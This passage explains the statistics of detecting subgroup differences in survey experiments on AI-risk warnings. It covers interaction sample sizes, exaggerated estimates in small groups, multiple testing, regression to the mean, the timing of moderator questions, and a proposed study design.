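An experiment can estimate a warning's average effect well but show very little about whose answers it changed, even when the response scale allows everyone's answer to change. Estimates for subgroups are less precise because each uses only part of the sample, and a comparison of two subgroups includes the chance errors of both.

### Why differences need so many people

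An estimate's standard error is roughly how far it would typically fall from the true value if researchers repeated the study many times. Suppose *N* people take part, half of them read a warning, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. Then

standard error of the average effect = 2σ/√*N*

Now suppose the sample also divides equally into two groups, such as men and women. Each group's effect comes from half as many people, which makes its standard error √2 times larger. Subtracting one group's effect from the other's multiplies the error by √2 again:

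standard error of the difference between groups = 4σ/√*N*

The true value has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If σ is 1, detecting an average effect of 0.2 requires 2.8 × 2/√*N* = 0.2, or 784 people. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the groups requires 2.8 × 4/√*N* = 0.1, or 12,544 people.

Detecting a difference between two groups' effects, called an interaction, takes sixteen times the sample needed to detect the overall effect if the difference is half as large. The statistician Andrew Gelman set out this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). The interaction's standard error is twice that of the overall effect, which quadruples the sample needed, and its smaller size quadruples it again.

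Some of Gelman's readers objected that a difference need not be half the average effect. He calls that assumption a reasonable default, and in a 2023 post on the same rule he shows how the factor changes under other assumptions. The table applies his reasoning to a warning with an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

| Pattern | Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Difference | People needed |
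|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move, by similar amounts | +0.15 | +0.25 | 0.1 | 12,544 |
| B moves three times as far | +0.10 | +0.30 | 0.2 | 3,136 |
| Only B moves | 0.00 | +0.40 | 0.4 | 784 |
| A backfires | −0.10 | +0.50 | 0.6 | 349 |

*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise bases its advice on whether an effect weakens, disappears or reverses in one group. A strong backfire in half the public would be easy to detect. Modest differences are harder to detect, but they distinguish strict parallel persuasion from a looser version in which everyone is persuaded, but some more than others.

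A difference between groups is harder to detect when the groups are unequal in size. If one group is a tenth of the sample, the standard error of the difference rises from 4σ/√*N* to about 6.7σ/√*N*, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes almost 35,000 people.

Experiments on AI are much smaller than this, and many divide their participants among several messages, which makes each group smaller still. One of the smallest, *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, had 400 American participants. The next table shows the effect size, in standard deviations, that each of four experiments had an 80% chance of detecting when comparing one message with no message. The figures don't include any precision gained by adjusting for background traits, and they assume that the 400 people formed two equal groups.

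| Experiment | People compared | Average effect | Difference between two halves | Difference between a tenth and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | 5,954 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Arntz and colleagues | about 2,570 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | about 860 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Labor-replacing AI | 400 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

Coppock estimated the effect of a typical persuasive message at 0.1 standard deviations. If a message of that strength worked on nine people in ten and had no effect on the tenth, all four experiments would probably miss the difference.

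In early 2019, Arntz and colleagues told some participants that automation need not reduce total employment, citing a study of industrial robots. Concern about unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations on average, mostly because it fell among people who had been pessimistic about technology. But only optimists then wanted less government intervention. Neutral participants wanted slightly more, and pessimists didn't change their views on it. People could well draw different policy conclusions from the same fact, and Arntz and colleagues had asked about prior beliefs before giving the information, so it couldn't have affected how participants were grouped. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than the average effect, so the exact pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

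### Exaggerated effects in small groups

Suppose 100 people in a sample of 1,000 dismiss AI risk, and half of them read a warning. The standard error of the warning's estimated effect on this group is 2/√100, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the true effect is also 0.2, the study has only a 17% chance of finding a significant effect.

A significant result in such a study is also likely to be wrong about the size of the effect. To be significant, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 0.39, almost twice the true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating how much a study's significant results would exaggerate the truth and how often they would have the wrong sign. Their method gives these results for the 100 dismissive people:

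| True effect | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Share of significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.40 | 52% | 0.55 | under 0.1% |
| +0.20 | 17% | 0.50 | 1% |
| +0.10 | 8% | 0.48 | 9% |
| +0.05 | 6% | 0.47 | 24% |

The significant estimates average about half a standard deviation whether the true effect is 0.05 or 0.40, so readers can learn very little from their size about how far dismissive people moved. In the last row, where a warning makes dismissive people very slightly more worried, nearly a quarter of the significant results show them becoming less worried. This matters for the hardening view because journals and reporters tend to prefer significant results, so a few small studies could give the warning an undeserved reputation for backfiring.

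Large samples can have the same problem if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Earlier research on birth ratios made a true difference above 1 point very unlikely. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from that study would have the wrong sign about a fifth of the time and would be eight times too large on average.

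Lakens (2025) criticizes these calculations in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*. He argues that the idea of a sign error is incoherent because it rules out an effect of exactly zero, and he would rather teach people to calculate the smallest estimate that could be significant. The practical advice is nearly the same either way. In the example, that estimate is 0.39, so anyone who thinks a short warning can't plausibly move dismissive people that far should distrust a significant result from 100 of them.

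### Many traits, many chances

Researchers can divide a sample by party, age, education, worldview, trust in science, AI use and much else. If none of ten traits affects how people respond, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Real traits overlap, which changes the figure but doesn't remove the danger. The danger is greatest when an experiment finds no average effect and its researchers then look for a group in which the warning worked. Gelman calls interactions the "escape valve" in studies of this kind. The search is unreliable because, by his calculation, a study with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a subgroup difference half that size. The estimated differences that do reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large.

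Researchers can limit the problem by choosing a few moderators in advance. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked people to choose between possible ways of regulating AI, the researchers preregistered five:

- how much people saw AI as a risk
- how unpredictable they thought it was
- what personal consequences they expected
- how internationalist they were
- whether they leaned left or right

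With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 23%, or 12% if researchers count only results in the direction they predicted. People who expected AI to affect them badly had a stronger preference for safety-oriented regulation in all three policy domains the study covered, which is more convincing than a single significant result. People on the left and right differed only modestly over whether government should regulate AI or companies should regulate themselves. These results are about policy preferences, so they don't show who would respond to a warning.

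A stricter remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten moderators, the threshold for each test would be 0.5%, and each would need a sample about 70% larger. Gelman's rule would then require roughly 21,300 people instead of 12,544.

### Significant in one group only

Researchers often conclude that two groups responded differently to a message because its effect was statistically significant in one group and not in the other. Gelman explains why this is a mistake in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. In his example, adapted to a warning, the estimated effect is 25 points among the unconcerned and 10 points among the dismissive, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 15 points with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, so chance could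 easily produce it.

The same thing can happen when the results look much further apart. A *p*-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no effect. Most researchers would ignore a *p*-value of 0.2 and treat 0.005 as strong evidence. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that two identical experiments could easily produce both, because the two estimates are only about 1.5 standard errors apart and the difference between them has its own standard error.

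If a warning affects two groups identically and a study has a 50% chance of detecting the effect in each, the study will find a significant effect in exactly one group half the time. Even with an 80% chance in each group, this will happen about a third of the time. Battiston and colleagues' finding that an optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention "only" among pessimists could have arisen this way. To show that an effect differs between groups, researchers have to estimate the difference itself and give its confidence interval.

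### Convergence that would happen anyway

People's answers to a question about worry vary by chance from day to day. Someone who gives an unusually low answer is probably having an unusually calm day and will tend to answer higher next time, even if nothing has changed their mind. For the same reason, people who give very high answers will tend to answer lower next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

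If the average and spread of answers stay the same, the expected second answer is approximately

average + *r* × (first answer − average)

where *r* is the correlation between people's two answers. Suppose the average on a 7-point scale is 4.5, *r* is 0.7, and a warning raises everyone's worry by 0.3 points.

| First answer | Second answer without warning | Second answer with warning | Change among readers | Effect of warning |
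|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.75 | 3.05 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| 7 | 6.25 | 6.55 | −0.45 | +0.30 |

Subtracting the change among people who read nothing from the change among readers gives the same effect, +0.30, for the unworried and the worried. This step is needed because answers drift toward the average even among people who read nothing. A researcher who surveyed only the readers would wrongly conclude that the warning had persuaded the unworried and backfired among the worried.

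A study that measures the same people before and after a message, with no comparison group, can't establish convergence. Researchers without a comparison group can reduce the problem by using one survey to sort people and a later one as the starting point, so that most of the drift happens before the message. But anything else that happened between the surveys, such as news about AI, could still have changed people's minds.

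### When to ask about prior views

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) demonstrates how badly a moderator can mislead when it is measured after the message. In an April 2017 experiment, participants read a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court judge. A random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the United States Supreme Court, which reduced support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a 4-point scale.

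They then divided people by how close they felt to Eid's ideology, which they had asked about after some people had read about the endorsement. The endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among people who felt close to her and lower it by 0.46 among everyone else. Both results were highly significant but biased. The endorsement had made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it. Random assignment therefore no longer made the two groups comparable.

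Waiting until after a warning to ask people how dismissive they are would cause the same bias, and so can dropping people who fail a comprehension test about the message. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 had adjusted for, or selected people by, a variable the treatment could have affected. In nine of the 35, the article itself showed that the treatment had affected that variable.

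Asking beforehand also has a drawback, because a question can influence how people read what follows. For example, asking someone whether they have heard that AI might cause human extinction is itself a mild warning. The comparison group would get it too, which could make the real warning's effect look smaller.

Researchers can ask the questions that sort people into groups either before or after the message. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) prove in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* that neither order reveals even the direction of a difference between groups without further assumptions, such as that asking early can shift answers in only one direction. They also analyze a design that asks a random half of participants before the message and the other half after it. Researchers had used it in Kenya to test whether people who felt insecure about their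 land responded more to politicians who talked about land. In a subset of 375 people, the estimated difference was between 25 and 50 percentage points under both orders, but it was significant only when the two halves were combined.

The danger from asking early may be small. Blackwell and colleagues describe a study by Sheagley and Clifford in which several experiments gave similar results whether people were asked just before the message or in an earlier survey. A separate survey a few weeks earlier is therefore probably the best choice for AI warnings, particularly if it mixes questions about AI with others.

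### What more elaborate models add

Multilevel models deal with noisy subgroups by moving each group's estimate toward the average of all groups. In a simple version, the adjusted estimate is

*w* × group's own estimate + (1 − *w*) × average effect

with *w* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²), where *s* is the standard error of the group's estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. Suppose the average effect is 0.2, τ is 0.1, and the 100 dismissive people have an estimate of −0.2 with a standard error of 0.2. Then *w* is only 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is +0.12. With 1,000 dismissive people and the same raw estimate, *w* would be about 0.7 and the adjusted estimate −0.09.

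A model that pulls each group's estimate toward the average guards against treating every odd result in a small group as a discovery. Gelman says in his reply to Lakens that corrections for multiple tests matter much less when researchers use such models. But the model assumes that the dismissive are one group among many, with an effect drawn from the same range as the others. If they are an exception, as the hardening view holds, the model will pull a true backfire toward the average and may hide it. The adjustment improves estimates across many groups overall, but it can't make up for a lack of information about one small group.

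A causal forest searches for moderators that nobody specified in advance. It builds many decision trees, each of which splits people by traits such as age or prior worry where the message's effect seems to differ most. In the usual version, each tree uses some people's answers to choose the splits and other people's answers to estimate the effects, so chance differences in the first group don't inflate the estimates. The forest then averages the trees to predict an effect for each kind of person. It might show, for example, that a warning affects older people only if they have never used a chatbot.

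A difference between subgroups found by a causal forest would be a good hypothesis for a new experiment. But finer subgroups contain fewer people, which makes their estimates less precise, and the forest can only use traits that researchers measured. If a survey never asked what people had already heard about AI risk, no algorithm could separate the unconcerned from the dismissive.

Neither method shows that a trait, such as AI use, causes the difference in response, because researchers randomly assign the warning but not the trait. Dismissive people may also be older, know more about computers or distrust journalists, and any of these could be why they respond less.

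Researchers can randomize some of the causes that the rival accounts propose. For example, they could show the arguments to a random half of people who have never heard them, two weeks before the main warning. If the warning then had less effect on that half, prior exposure would be the cause. Researchers can also vary whether people learn a party leader's position and how forcefully a warning is worded. Worldviews and long-held opinions are much harder to assign, so claims about their effect on people's responses will always rest partly on ruling out other explanations.

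### A study that could separate the accounts

A decisive study would survey people at least two weeks before the warning. The survey would measure worry with several questions, on scales that leave room for answers to rise or fall. It would also ask which arguments about AI risk people had heard and what they thought of them, and include party, the worldview scales and a science quiz. Researchers could then separate the unconcerned from the dismissive, and very worried people who haven't heard the arguments from those who know them.

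In a second survey, a random half of each group would read a warning without counterarguments, and the rest would read about something unrelated. Everyone would answer the worry questions again straight afterwards and a month later. For a warning that raises worry by around 0.2 standard deviations, the accounts predict effects roughly like these:

| Account | Unconcerned | Dismissive | Worried newcomers | Informed worriers |
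|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel persuasion | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Convergence | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Hardening | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Awareness | +0.35 | +0.05 | +0.35 | +0.05 |

A study that compared only low-worry with high-worry people could not distinguish between some of these accounts. If the two low-worry groups were the same size, awareness and parallel persuasion would both predict an average effect of +0.20 across them.

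Cultural cognition makes no definite prediction about the four groups. Researchers would test it by checking whether responses to the warning differ more by worldview among people who do well on the science quiz. To test the party-line view, they would need an extra sample in which they also tell some people, chosen at random, that a leader of their own party dismisses AI risk. In its full form, this view predicts that the warning will have no effect on those people.

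An equivalence test could treat half the average effect, or 0.1 standard deviations, as the smallest difference that matters. If the whole 95% confidence interval for a difference lies between −0.1 and +0.1, the groups respond similarly. If the whole interval is above +0.1 or below −0.1, they differ by enough to matter. If it crosses either bound, it is unclear how similar the groups are, though the result may still show that one group's views moved further.

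Asking about worry both before and after halves the sample needed if the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, because adjusting for the first removes about half of the variation in the second. Even so, if two groups respond identically, each would need about 4,300 people for an 80% chance that the interval fits inside the bounds. Four groups would need about 17,200 people in total. The party test would need a further 1,600 or so from each party.

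Finding enough dismissive people would be the main expense. In Quinnipiac's poll, 11% of respondents were not concerned at all that AI could threaten human survival. If half of those have considered the arguments and rejected them, researchers would have to screen about 78,000 people to recruit 4,300. Several teams could share the work by running the same design and pooling their data. Dismissive people would make up a much larger share of the sample than of the public, so researchers would have to weight the groups to estimate the warning's effect on the whole country.

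A test of backfire alone would need a smaller sample. About 1,600 dismissive people would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, and finding them would mean screening about 29,000 people. YouGov screened more than that for the British experiment on office tasks with ChatGPT.

Dropout can bias the estimates from the follow-up a month later. If the warning annoyed some dismissive readers so much that they refused the last survey, the more receptive ones would remain, and the group would look easier to persuade than it was. Researchers should therefore compare dropout rates with and without the warning in each group, and calculate how much the result would change if everyone who left had become less worried.
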